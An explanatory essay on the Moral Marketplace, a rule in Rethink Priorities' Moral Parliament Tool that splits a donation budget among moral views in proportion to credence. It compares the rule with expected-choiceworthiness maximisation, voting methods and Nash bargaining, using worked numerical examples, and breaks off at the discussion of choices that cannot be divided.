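# The Moral Marketplace: dividing a budget among moral views in proportion to credence

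## How the Moral Marketplace divides a budget

The Moral Marketplace is a rule for dividing a budget when a donor is unsure which moral view is correct. Each view gets a share equal to the donor's degree of belief in it, and that share goes to whatever the view favours most. The rule is one of several in the Moral Parliament Tool, a web application that the research organisation Rethink Priorities released in 2024.

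The Moral Marketplace addresses moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral view is correct rather than about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives the example of Jane, who intends to give away her fortune. One moral theory implies that she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and another that she should support local soup kitchens. Jane could know exactly what every dollar would achieve and still not know which theory to follow.

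Jane can give each theory a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly she believes it. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd (2022) gives the example of an investment banker with 60% credence in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of her earnings. A metanormative method is a rule for turning credences like hers, together with what each theory recommends, into a decision. The Moral Marketplace is among the simplest such methods. It divides the budget in proportion to credence, so a theory with 60% credence gets 60% of the money.

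### Worldviews, projects and scores

Arvo Muñoz Morán and Derek Shiller developed the tool, and Hayley Clatterbuck and Bob Fischer wrote its introduction. The tool has three parts: a set of worldviews, a set of charitable projects, and a menu of methods for dividing the money when the worldviews disagree.

A worldview is a set of moral commitments, which the tool stores as weights from 0 (no importance) to 1 (full importance). The weights cover five topics: which creatures benefit, whether they are alive now or will exist later, whether a project creates good things or prevents bad ones, what kind of value it produces, and how much risk is acceptable. The tool's Kantian worldview gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, and gives weight to justice but not to pleasure or pain. Its hedonistic consequentialist worldview gives full weight to pleasure and pain and none to flourishing,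 and weights fish and invertebrates by their capacity to feel. Users can change any of these settings. Factual beliefs, such as how many people a project would reach, are set for each project rather than each worldview, so the worldviews in a given run differ only in their values.

The original tool contains 19 hypothetical projects, among them a tuberculosis programme, a shrimp welfare group and a charity for artists. Each has a profile showing where its benefits go, say 90% to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. Each also has a scale, which is how much good the project would do if it succeeded, as judged by someone who fully valued all its effects. A separate risk setting gives the chances that the project fails, backfires or does far better than expected.

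The tool uses these numbers to score a project under each worldview. It multiplies the share of the project's effects that fall under a given heading by the weight the worldview puts on that heading and by the project's scale (Clatterbuck 2025, *Navigating donation dilemmas*). The result, labelled "utility" in the tool, is what philosophers would call the project's choiceworthiness, meaning how strongly the moral view favours it.

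Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues adapted the tool to medical budgets in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources* and published all their weights. One of their worldviews, Rule of Rescue, gives priority to the people in most immediate danger. It gives present people a weight of 1 and future people a weight of 0. Antiviral drugs for hospital patients send all their benefits to present people, so they score 1 on this dimension. Research on a new vaccine sends only 10% of its benefits to present people, so it scores 0.1. On a second dimension, saving lives has a weight of 1 and improving them 0.1. The antivirals, whose benefits are nine-tenths lifesaving, score 0.91, and the research, with an even mix, scores 0.55. The antivirals rank higher under Rule of Rescue because they score at least as high as the research on all six dimensions in the study, and every project has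 the same scale.

It is not entirely clear how the dimensions combine. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe them as adding to the overall score. But a shrimp project is worth nothing to a worldview on which shrimp do not matter, which fits multiplication better, because in a sum the project would still receive points for reducing suffering. Both methods are poorly suited to views that forbid certain acts outright, since a low score can count against a rights violation but cannot rule it out. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that deontological views, which judge acts by duties and prohibitions, may not fit the scheme.

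### Delegates

The tool represents credences as delegates in a simulated parliament. Someone with 50% credence in Kantianism and 50% in common-sense morality could give each ten delegates. The parliament idea comes from a model that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2009, according to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) later developed a version in which delegates, assigned in proportion to credence, vote on decisions. Under the Moral Marketplace, delegates don't debate or vote, and each worldview's share of the money depends only on how many delegates it has.

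The seats can also represent actual people. A family or a foundation can give each member a delegate, and the budget then splits by head count instead of by credence. The two uses can be combined. Suppose one of six participants is equally drawn to utilitarianism and to the capabilities approach, which focuses on whether people have the freedoms and resources they need to flourish. Clatterbuck and colleagues would give that participant one delegate for each view and give everyone else two delegates as well. Each delegate then controls a twelfth of the budget, so the undecided participant has the same one-sixth share as everyone else.

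### The rule and an example

Let B be the budget and pᵢ the credence in worldview i, with the credences adding up to 1. Worldview i controls pᵢ × B. That money goes wherever it does most good by the worldview's own scores, and each project receives the sum of what the worldviews assign to it:

money for project j = x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + … + xₙⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the amount the donor gives to project j on behalf of worldview i, and the amounts for each worldview add up to pᵢ × B. A worldview "spends" its share in the sense that the donor spends it according to that worldview's ranking.

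When returns are constant, the last dollar given to a project does as much good as the first. The value of a worldview's spending is then the sum of each project's score times the money it gets. Moving a dollar from a lower-scoring project to a higher-scoring one always raises that sum, so each worldview's whole share goes to its highest-scoring project. A project's funding is therefore B times the combined credence of the worldviews that rank it first.

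In an invented case with three views and three causes, a donor with $1 million has 45% credence in view A, 35% in view B and 20% in view C. In a parliament of 20 seats, the views would get nine, seven and four delegates.

| View | Credence | Bed nets | Hen welfare | Pandemic prevention | Where its share goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10 | 0 | 6 | Bed nets |
| B | 35% | 2 | 10 | 7 | Hen welfare |
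| C | 20% | 1 | 0 | 100 | Pandemic prevention |

Bed nets receive $450,000, hen welfare $350,000 and pandemic prevention $200,000.

Most of the numbers in the table don't affect the split. Views A and B both rank pandemic prevention second, fairly close behind their favourites, but none of a view's share goes to its second choice. Changing View C's 100 to a 2 would also leave the split the same. The method never has to compare one view's 10 with another view's 100. This is helpful because Rethink Priorities chose the tool's default scales so that the worldviews would rank the projects in an intuitive order, and the Moral Marketplace needs only an order when returns are constant.

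The drawback is that tiny differences at the top of a ranking can move a lot of money. In a maternal health example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, a campaign against child marriage and a programme to enrol girls in school get very similar scores, with the campaign usually a little ahead. Emergency obstetric care and trained attendants for rural health centres form another close pair. With constant returns, the money tends to go to the slightly preferred project in each pair. There is good reason to doubt the second decimal place of these scores, so such a result deserves little weight.

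### Diminishing returns

Real projects can seldom use unlimited money equally well, so the tool has a setting for diminishing returns. With it on, each further dollar to a project does less good than the one before, and splitting a worldview's share among several projects may do the most good by that worldview's standards. Users can make the decline steeper or switch it off.

The Moral Marketplace divides money because of moral uncertainty, but diminishing returns are a separate reason to do so. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explains that a donor who is certain of a single moral view may still diversify once the best opportunities run out, whereas moral uncertainty gives a reason to divide money between views even if they never run out. The Moral Marketplace splits money between views whenever their favourites differ, regardless of diminishing returns, while diminishing returns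 add splits within views.

Diminishing returns also allow projects that no view ranks first to get funding. In a COVID-19 example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, six worldviews each control a sixth of the budget, and enforcement of mask mandates gets nothing because it has little value under any of the six. With diminishing returns, it would get some money.

The effect can be large. If, in the three-view example, the good a project does grows with the square root of the money it receives (the tool's own curve may differ), the best way to divide each view's share, considered on its own, is in proportion to the squares of that view's scores. View A's scores of 10 and 6 give a ratio of 100 to 36, so about 33 of its 45 percentage points go to bed nets and 12 to pandemic prevention. About 23 of view B's points go to hen welfare, 11 to pandemic prevention and 1 to bed nets, and practically all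 of view C's still go to pandemic prevention. Overall, bed nets get 34% of the budget, hen welfare 23% and pandemic prevention 43%. Pandemic prevention came last with constant returns but now comes first because it also receives money as the second choice of views A and B.

That calculation has each view plan as if the other two were spending nothing. This assumption is odd if returns diminish with the total a project receives, since view C's 20% has already funded the best opportunities in pandemic prevention. If each view instead takes the others' spending into account, view A compares projects with 45% of the budget already in bed nets and 20% in pandemic prevention. On view A, a further dollar is then worth 10/√0.45, or 14.9, in bed nets and 6/√0.20, or 13.4, in pandemic prevention, up to a common factor, so its share stays in bed nets. On view B, the figures are 16.9 for hen welfare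 and 15.7 for pandemic prevention, so its share stays in hen welfare. The budget therefore splits into 45% for bed nets, 35% for hen welfare and 20% for pandemic prevention, the same as under constant returns.

So pandemic prevention gets either 43% or 20% of the same budget, depending on an easily overlooked modelling choice. Neither the introduction by Rethink Priorities nor the paper by Clatterbuck and colleagues makes clear which calculation the tool performs, and the remark about mask mandates is consistent with both. A user who switches on diminishing returns should be wary of the exact percentages for this reason, and also because the size of the scores then matters as well as their order.

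### Two uses of the name

Two years before the tool appeared, Plant used the phrase "moral marketplace" for a different idea. Plant imagines a person as a set of sub-agents, each fully committed to one moral view and holding money and time in proportion to the person's credence in that view. The sub-agents bargain, and the right choice is whatever they agree on. When they have nothing to offer one another, the person's resources are split in proportion to credence. In Plant's example, a donor has 60% credence in a view that prioritizes reducing risks to human survival, such as those from unsafe AI, and 40% in a view that prioritizes global poverty. Neither sub-agent can gain from a deal, so each funds its own cause.

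The tool divides the budget into proportional shares without any bargaining. Clatterbuck and colleagues still list the Moral Marketplace among their bargaining methods, alongside Nash bargaining, which starts from the same split but lets the worldviews move to a better allocation. Nash bargaining is closer to what Plant had in mind.

Kaczmarek and colleagues call the split without bargaining Proportionality. Under this rule, someone with x% credence in a moral theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. The tool works almost the same way, but they count an option as recommended if the theory merely permits it. A theory that permits several options therefore leaves the donor some choice, while the tool selects the option with the highest score. They reserve the market image for their own Moral Marketplace Theory, in which the theories own their proportional shares and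 may also trade. Jane's two theories have nothing to trade, so her money goes to deworming and soup kitchens in proportion to her credences either way.

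## How its results differ from voting, maximising and following one view

The tool has eight methods for dividing a budget. Two of them, the Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining, start from proportional shares. The other six tend to put most of the money into one or two projects, and which projects those are often depends on the method. The three-view example shows how each of the six works. View A (45% credence) favours bed nets, view B (35%) favours hen welfare and view C (20%) favours pandemic prevention. Returns are constant unless stated otherwise.

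My Favorite Theory does whatever the view with the highest credence recommends, so bed nets get everything.

Ranked choice voting gives the same result. No project has a majority of first choices, so pandemic prevention, which has the fewest, drops out. View C's 20% then goes to its second choice, bed nets, bringing their total to 65%.

Borda voting scores each project by its place in each view's ranking. With three projects, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none, and these points are multiplied by the view's credence in percentage points. Pandemic prevention gets 120 points, bed nets 110 and hen welfare 70. Pandemic prevention wins the whole budget because no view ranks it last.

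Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC) averages each project's scores across the views, weighted by credence, and picks the allocation with the highest average. Pandemic prevention averages 0.45 × 6 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.20 × 100 = 25.15, against 5.4 for bed nets and 3.5 for hen welfare, so it gets the whole budget. About 20 of those 25 points come from View C, which has only a fifth of the credence. Even with the square-root returns used earlier, pandemic prevention would get 94% of the budget.

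Maximin, which comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, ignores credence and makes the lowest score among the views as high as possible. If all the money goes to pandemic prevention, view A's score is 6, view B's is 7 and the third view's is 100. Moving money into bed nets raises A's score and lowers B's until both are about 6.4, with 11% of the budget in bed nets and 89% in pandemic prevention.

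Under approval voting, delegates approve every allocation that scores above a threshold, and the allocation with the most approvals wins. The outcome depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 5, all three views approve both of giving everything to pandemic prevention and of the marketplace's split, which they score at 5.7, 5.8 and 20.45, so a tie-breaking rule has to decide. With a threshold of 8, no allocation satisfies both A and B. The winning allocations satisfy A and C, with at least half the money in bed nets and some in pandemic prevention.

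### What moves each result

Three changes to the example show what each method is sensitive to. The first splits view A into two variants with 22.5% credence each, which differ on some obscure point but score these projects identically. The second multiplies all of view B's scores by 100. The third adds another bed-net charity, which every view scores slightly below the original one.

| Method | Original result | View A divided | View B × 100 | Second net charity |
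|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Marketplace | 45% nets, 35% hens, 20% pandemics | Same | Same | Same |
| My Favorite Theory | Nets | Hens | Same | Same |
| Ranked choice | Nets | Same | Same | Same |
| Borda | Pandemics | Same | Same | Nets |
| MEC | Pandemics | Same | Hens | Same |
| Maximin | 11% nets, 89% pandemics | Same | 91% nets, 9% pandemics | Same |

My Favorite Theory switches to hens because view B now has more credence than either half of view A, although nobody has learned anything new about hens or nets. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, consider this the method's deepest problem. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed counting two theories as one whenever a person is certain that the two will never differ on what to do. MacAskill and colleagues reply that real people would then have only a tiny credence in each theory. Their example is Tracy, who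 has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. The 98 versions agree about her decision, yet under My Favorite Theory she should follow utilitarianism.

One repair is My Favorite Option, the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right, whichever theories support it. With constant returns, the Moral Marketplace is close to a proportional version of that rule, so dividing a theory into variants does not change its result.

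MEC responds to the second change because it uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Rethink Priorities found the same sensitivity when it used the tool to test the Cassandra Fund, a hypothetical project that raises public awareness of threats to human survival to get safety laws passed. In a parliament with every worldview equally represented, the fund did poorly under MEC at its default scale. A tenfold increase in scale made it a favourite under MEC but not under approval voting. Under the marketplace with constant returns, a larger scale changes the allocation only if it makes a project some worldview's top choice, and then only that worldview's share moves.

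Ranked choice also passes all three tests, so stability alone is a weak argument for the marketplace. The clearer difference is that ranked choice gives no money to the options that rank highest under views with a combined 55% of the credence.

### The COVID-19 case

Clatterbuck and colleagues compared the methods on their COVID-19 example, in which six worldviews are equally represented. The five options a local government could fund were air filtration in schools, enforcement of mask mandates, antivirals for hospitals, research on a new vaccine, and outreach to increase the use of existing vaccines. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* gives results for the same parliament with diminishing returns.

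| Method | Constant returns | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Marketplace | Several projects, but nothing for mask mandates | Some money for mask mandates too |
| MEC | Everything to vaccine research | A slight majority to the two vaccine projects |
| Maximin | A very even split | A tilt towards antivirals |
| Approval voting | The two vaccine projects only | Mostly the vaccine projects, less for the other three |
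| Borda and ranked choice | Vaccine outreach | Vaccine outreach |
| My Favorite Theory | No result, because six views tie | No result |

Vaccine research won under MEC because two worldviews strongly favoured it: the utilitarian and the "social engineer", which aims at the health of future societies. Outreach won the Borda vote because every worldview ranked it fairly high. Only half the voters approved of the allocation that won under approval voting. The maximin results are puzzling because diminishing returns should make a split more even. The two write-ups may have used different settings.

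The marketplace gives mask mandates no money. Clatterbuck and colleagues attribute this to low scores, but their published weights suggest that it happens because no worldview ranks mask mandates first. Multiplying each project's scores across the six dimensions puts mask mandates second for three of the six worldviews. On the utilitarian view they score 0.61, against 0.67 for vaccine research. Their average across all six worldviews is 0.17, higher than air filtration's 0.15 and antivirals' 0.14. Yet air filtration and antivirals each get a sixth of the budget, because each is the top choice of one worldview.

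This calculation also gives some evidence that the tool multiplies its dimensions rather than adding them. Multiplying reproduces the reported winners under MEC, Borda and ranked choice. Adding would make outreach the winner under MEC, and it would make mask mandates the utilitarian favourite, giving them a sixth of the marketplace budget. However, multiplying gives outreach nearly two-thirds of the budget under maximin, where Clatterbuck and colleagues report a very even split.

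With more social engineers and utilitarians in the parliament, nearly all the methods favoured vaccine research. The results of the marketplace and Nash bargaining changed less, because the minority worldviews still controlled part of the budget.

### Torn Up and the comparison of stakes

Philosophers have argued most about MEC, which Kaczmarek and colleagues describe as the most popular method in the literature. They test it on the case of Jane, who must choose between deworming and soup kitchens, which they call Torn Up. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d% of her money to deworming, the first theory values her donations at 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d, and the second at d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d. The expected value is

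0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This rises with every dollar moved to deworming, so MEC gives deworming the whole budget, for a value of 340. The proportional split, with d = 60, has a value of 308.

MEC can recommend a proportional split only by coincidence. For example, it would choose exactly 60% and 40% if each theory valued only its own charity, the stakes were equal, and every doubling of a charity's money added the same amount of good.

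The calculation also assumes that one unit of good on the first theory equals one unit on the second. If a dollar for soup kitchens were worth eight units on the second theory instead of five, soup kitchens would average 3.8 units per dollar against 3.4 for deworming, and under MEC Jane's whole fortune would go to soup kitchens. The same would happen at any value above seven. Jane therefore needs to know how the two theories' units compare, but it isn't obvious that there is a fact about this. Kaczmarek and colleagues contrast an absolutist ethics, which sorts acts only into the permitted and the forbidden, with a form of utilitarianism that ranks outcomes only as better or worse. It is hard to see what scale these two theories could share.

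MacAskill and colleagues think such comparisons are often meaningful. On their account, "utilitarianism" is a family of theories that rank options identically but assign them different stakes. A person has to divide her credence among these theories using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments, as elsewhere in ethics. This gives the comparison a meaning, but a donor whose whole budget depends on whether the right number is six or eight still has little basis for choosing between them.

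When no comparison between the theories is available, their scores can still be put on a common scale by rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance. In the three-view example, MEC still chooses pandemic prevention after this adjustment, and multiplying view B's scores by 100 no longer changes the result. However, the adjustment would also remove any real difference in stakes between the theories.

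Maximin also requires comparing how satisfied different views are, because it has to identify the least satisfied one. Approval voting requires such comparisons too if every view faces the same threshold, whereas the Moral Marketplace does not.

### Lives or Souls

A method is fanatical if a tiny credence in a theory with enormous stakes can settle a decision. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with a case called Lives or Souls. A donor is extremely confident that she should give to the Against Malaria Foundation, where her donation will save a child's life. She has also seen evidence that an imaginary charity, the Against Hell Foundation, reliably converts people to a religion according to which unbelievers suffer eternal damnation. She has almost no faith in that religion, but according to its teachings, saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life.

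As an invented example, suppose her credence in the religion is 0.1%, a soul is worth a million lives, and the same donation would save either one child or one soul. Under MEC, saving the soul has an expected value of 1,000 lives, so she gives all her money to the Against Hell Foundation. Under the marketplace, she gives it 0.1% of her money, or $1,000 out of $1 million, and would give the same amount if a soul were worth a trillion lives.

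MacAskill and colleagues accept that fanaticism is a serious problem. They say MEC breaks down if theories can hold that an act is infinitely wrong, because almost any option is then infinitely wrong on some theory and infinitely right on another, so the average is undefined. Their main reply is that the problem isn't specific to morality. A person who is sure of her values can still wonder whether going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven, and ordinary decision theory has no fully satisfactory answer to that either. They expect the best solution for ordinary decision theory to work for moral uncertainty too.

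That is a fair defence of MEC as a theory, but it doesn't help a donor who has to allocate money before anyone finds the solution. The marketplace limits how much of her money can go to an improbable view. This counts in its favour only if fanaticism is a mistake, which Kaczmarek and colleagues regard as unsettled.

### The case for maximising

The main positive argument for MEC is that it treats moral uncertainty the same way that uncertainty about facts is treated by expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who is unsure whether chickens are persons and so whether she may eat them. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. It would be strange, they argue, if she had to find out which before she could decide.

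The marketplace treats a donor's doubt about facts differently from her doubt about moral views. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that helping shrimp does ten times as much good as bed nets and an 80% chance that it does none. If she doubts whether shrimp can feel, and she is neutral about risk, shrimp welfare gets the whole budget because its expected value is twice that of bed nets. It gets only 20% if she doubts whether shrimp suffering matters morally. For many donors the doubt is probably a mixture of the two, and the two are hard to separate.

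Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the two kinds of uncertainty differ importantly, since a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, while moral theories may have no common unit. They also find it more natural to look for a good compromise between moral theories than for a good bet on them. They present these points as reasons to doubt the analogy, not as a refutation of MEC.

Lloyd considers whether proportional splits appeal to people because of a bias. Many investors spread their savings evenly over whatever funds a provider offers, so they put four-fifths into bonds if the menu has four bond funds and one share fund, and four-fifths into shares if the numbers are reversed. The wish to split donations could come from the same apparent bias. Lloyd answers that his intuition about the moral case survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about investments, but this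 gives readers who don't share his intuition little reason to be persuaded.

A more formal argument comes from Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, who adapt a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. They assume that each moral theory has consistent preferences over gambles, in the sense that expected utility theory requires, and that the person deciding does too. They also assume that if every theory finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the person. It follows that her choices must maximise a weighted sum of the theories' scores,

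U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

where uᵢ is theory i's score, none of the weights c₁ to cₙ is negative, and the weights stay the same from one decision to the next. MEC passes, with credences as the weights.

The marketplace does not maximise a fixed weighted sum of the theories' values. In Torn Up, a 60–40 split maximises a weighted sum only if the two theories have equal weight, and then every split is equally good. If soup kitchens become twice as effective, each theory still prefers its own charity, so the marketplace still divides the money 60–40. But that split now maximises a weighted sum only if the first theory has three times the weight of the second. No set of weights fits both decisions, except zero for both theories.

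This is a real drawback, but the theorem supports MEC less than it may seem to. It leaves the weights open, so My Favorite Theory also meets its conditions, with a weight of one on the favourite and zero on the rest. Hänni and Popper themselves criticise that method for ignoring stakes. Someone who sees a split as a fair compromise can also reject the assumption that a morally uncertain person must have the preferences of an expected utility maximiser.

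It is harder to answer the objection that fixed shares ignore how much is at stake. Suppose that on a theory with 60% credence, one charity does 10 units of good per dollar and another does 9.9, while on a theory with 40% credence, the first does 0.1 and the second does 10. The marketplace gives 60% of the money to the first charity, although each of those dollars does only 1% more good on one theory and 99% less on the other. This objection holds even if we can't compare amounts of good between theories, because each percentage is calculated within a single theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues designed Torn Up so that the decision is unusually important on both theories. Over a series of decisions, they say, it seems appropriate to give priority each time to the theories on which that decision matters more than the other decisions do.

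The marketplace can do badly by the standards of every theory involved. In an example from Lloyd, a theory with 51% credence scores three options 10, 9 and −10, and a theory with 49% credence scores them −10, 9 and 10. MEC picks the middle option, which has an expected value of 9. If the options were charities, the marketplace would give 51% of the money to the first, 49% to the third and none to the middle one. That split would be worth 0.2 on the first theory and −0.2 on the second, whereas giving everything to the middle charity would be worth 9 on both.

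## What bargaining between moral views adds

The marketplace's split can be worse than some other allocation by every view's standards. In the three-view example, spending 45% on bed nets, 35% on hen welfare and 20% on pandemic prevention scores 5.7 on view A, 5.8 on view B and 20.45 on view C. Giving everything to pandemic prevention would score 6, 7 and 100. The marketplace can't produce this allocation because the donor spends each share separately.

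Economists call such a change, which is better for at least one party and worse for none, a Pareto improvement. Bargaining methods are ways to find these improvements. The donor imagines a representative for each view, who cares only about what matters according to that view and can make agreements with the others. The donor then does what the representatives would agree to.

### The bargain in the three-view example

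Suppose representatives A and B both agree to switch to pandemic prevention. A loses 1.8 points by moving its 45% out of bed nets but gains 2.1 when B moves its 35% out of hen welfare, so A comes out 0.3 points ahead. B loses 1.05 points from its own move and gains 2.25 from A's, so it comes out 1.2 points ahead. C gains almost 80 points without giving anything up, because its money was already going to pandemic prevention.

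Other deals also beat the split. If the rest goes to pandemic prevention, bed nets can have any share up to 24% before view B does worse than under the marketplace. Nash bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is a rule for choosing among such deals. It selects the one with the largest product of the parties' gains. Each party's gain is measured from the disagreement point, the outcome that follows if the parties reach no agreement. Here that is the proportional split. With credences as exponents, the quantity to maximise is

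(u_A − 5.7)^0.45 × (u_B − 5.8)^0.35 × (u_C − 20.45)^0.20

where u_A, u_B and u_C are the three views' scores for an allocation. The maximum is at about 9% for bed nets and 91% for pandemic prevention, which scores 6.4, 6.5 and 91. Bed nets get something because A gains so little from the all-pandemics deal that a small concession to A raises the product.

View C's score of 100 barely affects this result. If it were 2, pandemic prevention would still get 90%. Multiplying all of a view's scores by the same number doesn't change the result, so Nash bargaining, like the marketplace, needs no common unit between theories. But it needs more than each view's ranking. If view A scored pandemic prevention at 5 instead of 6, the share for bed nets would nearly double, to 18%, while the marketplace's split would stay the same.

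*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) uses the exponents so that a theory's credence affects its bargaining power. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave them out, so credence matters only through the disagreement point, and they consider the difference unimportant for their purposes. Without the exponents, bed nets get 7% in the three-view example, and dividing view A into two identical variants would raise that to 12% because A's gain would count twice. With the exponents, dividing a view changes nothing, which is a good reason to keep them.

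The tool's Nash method, as Clatterbuck and colleagues describe it, also allows moves away from the proportional split. These moves can undo much of the diversification that attracts people to the marketplace. In the example, hen welfare goes from 35% of the budget to nothing. But it is hard to object on behalf of view B, since the new allocation scores higher under that view.

### When donations cancel out

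The case for bargaining is strongest when one theory's spending undoes another's. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' Procreation case, Jane splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism, on which adding happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility programme that leads to two more births or a contraception programme that leads to two fewer. Malaria nets also have some value on both theories, though less than the programme each theory favours.

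If Jane splits her money between the two programmes, their effects cancel and she might as well have given nothing. Telling each representative what the other plans to do doesn't help, because whatever the anti-natalist does, the utilitarian still gets a better outcome by funding fertility, and the anti-natalist likewise gets a better outcome by funding the opposing programme. They need an agreement that binds both of them.

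Let f, c and m be the shares of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that total utilitarianism values her donations at 10f − 10c + 3m and anti-natalism values them at −10f + 10c + 3m. The even split is worth zero on both theories, so the Nash solution maximises

(10f − 10c + 3m)(−10f + 10c + 3m) = 9m² − 100(f − c)²

Any imbalance between fertility and contraception lowers this, and more money for nets raises it. So all the money goes to nets, which is worth 3 on each theory. Even if nets were a poor compromise, worth 0.1 instead of 3, they would still get all the money, because the alternative is worth nothing.

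Unequal credences complicate the deal. Plant points out that, in a similar case, a representative with £1,000 might refuse to compromise with one who has £1, and instead let the other cancel a tiny part of its work. That rules out moving all the money to the compromise, but each side can still withdraw £1 from the contest and put it into the option they both like. In Procreation with 80% credence in total utilitarianism, the utilitarian would reject giving everything to nets, because it values that at 3 and the split at 6. The Nash solution with credences as exponents gives about 64% to fertility and 36% to nets, which both sides prefer to the split.

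### Moral Marketplace Theory

In Moral Marketplace Theory, Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution to determine which contract the representatives of the moral theories make. If no trade would help both sides, the budget stays split in proportion to credence. This happens in the case Torn Up, where Jane chooses between deworming and soup kitchens.

They adopt Nash's solution because it is the only one that meets four conditions. Rescaling a party's scores must not change the result. No available alternative may be better for one party and at least as good for the rest. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. And removing an option the parties would not have chosen must make no difference. All else equal, the solution also favours even gains. A deal that gives two parties 4 points each has a product of 16, so it beats one that gives them 2 and 6, which has a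 product of 12.

The theory needs an extra rule when one party is indifferent. George has savings for his dream car and gets a letter asking him to donate them to the Against Malaria Foundation. He has most of his credence in a common-sense morality that permits either choice, and some in Peter Singer's utilitarianism, which requires him to donate. The common-sense representative gains nothing from any deal, so the Nash product is zero whatever George does. The second of Nash's conditions would favour donating everything, since that is better on one theory and no worse on the other. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead stipulate that George may either donate everything or donate only the Singerian share and put the rest towards the car. This stipulation, rather than the bargaining, prevents a small credence from making morality very demanding.

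### Choosing the disagreement point

If two people haggling over a house fail to agree, no sale takes place. Moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so someone has to choose their disagreement point, the outcome if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three main candidates. The first is doing nothing. The second, random dictator, is a lottery in which each theory's chance of making the whole decision equals its credence. The third, anti-utopia, is an imaginary outcome that each theory scores as low as its worst available option.

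Anti-utopia has the awkward feature that adding an option neither theory favours can change which option wins, as one of their own examples shows. A grant-maker has applications for cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, and the local eradication of a disease that affects humans and some animals. A utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures scores them 10, 20 and 15, and one that counts only humans scores them 10, 0 and 9. With equal credence in each, bargaining from anti-utopia selects the disease project. A fourth applicant then proposes injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals for migraine research, which scores −50 and 0. This lowers the worst available score on the first theory from 10 to −50, which weakens that theory's bargaining position so much that cash transfers now win.

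As a remedy, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest working out the worst scores without counting options that are worse than some alternative on every theory. The proportional split doesn't need this remedy because it depends only on the option each theory ranks highest.

The random-dictator lottery is closer to the proportional split. The two have the same expected value on every theory when returns are constant, but they differ when returns diminish. Suppose a donor has 80% credence in one theory and 20% in another, each theory values only its own charity, and the good done grows with the square root of the money. If the representatives start from their proportional shares, neither can gain from a trade, and the split stays at 80% and 20%. If they start from the random-dictator lottery, the Nash solution with exponents gives the first charity about 90%. Moral Marketplace Theory therefore needs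 the proportional shares as its disagreement point to preserve the proportional split.

The tool's developers found that their results depended heavily on the disagreement point, which they call the default. They first used the proportional split as the default and found that real bargains were rare. There was often a project that suited each worldview well, so every worldview did better with its own share of the budget than with any compromise. This fits Rethink Priorities' finding that the marketplace and Nash bargaining behave very similarly in the tool.

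The condition for a trade is demanding. Suppose returns are constant and two views each assign no value to the other's favourite project. Each view values a third project at some fraction of its own favourite, and that project can support a trade only if the two fractions add up to more than 1. A project worth 60% of one favourite and 50% of the other would qualify, but one worth 50% and 40% would not. The credences don't affect whether a trade is possible.

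Using a neutral zero as the default produces more compromises, but the developers noted that many worldviews would then do better with their own share of the budget. They also gave an example in which changing the default reverses the outcome. Measured from the status quo, option A gives two worldviews gains of 2 and 10, while option B gives them 4 and 6. B wins because the product of its gains is 24, against 20 for A. If gains are instead measured from the worst possible outcome, which the first worldview considers vastly worse than the status quo and the second only slightly worse, they become 10,002 and 12 for A and 10,004 and 8 for B. A then wins by about 120,000 to 80,000. A party that is content with the default has a strong bargaining position because it has little to gain from a deal.

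This counts against treating Nash bargaining as a neutral procedure. The proportional split is the most natural starting point for someone who already thinks each view is entitled to its share, but the bargaining doesn't establish that entitlement.

### Choices that cannot be divided

Proportional shares make sense for money, but many moral decisions are all or nothing. In Trolley, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, into its path. You have 10% credence in a theory that requires you to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. You can't divide this decision between the theories in proportion to your credence, because you either push George or you don't.

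Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each theory's representative a lottery ticket instead of a share of the money. Each ticket's chance of winning equals the credence in that theory, and the winner decides what to do. The representatives can make contracts before the draw.

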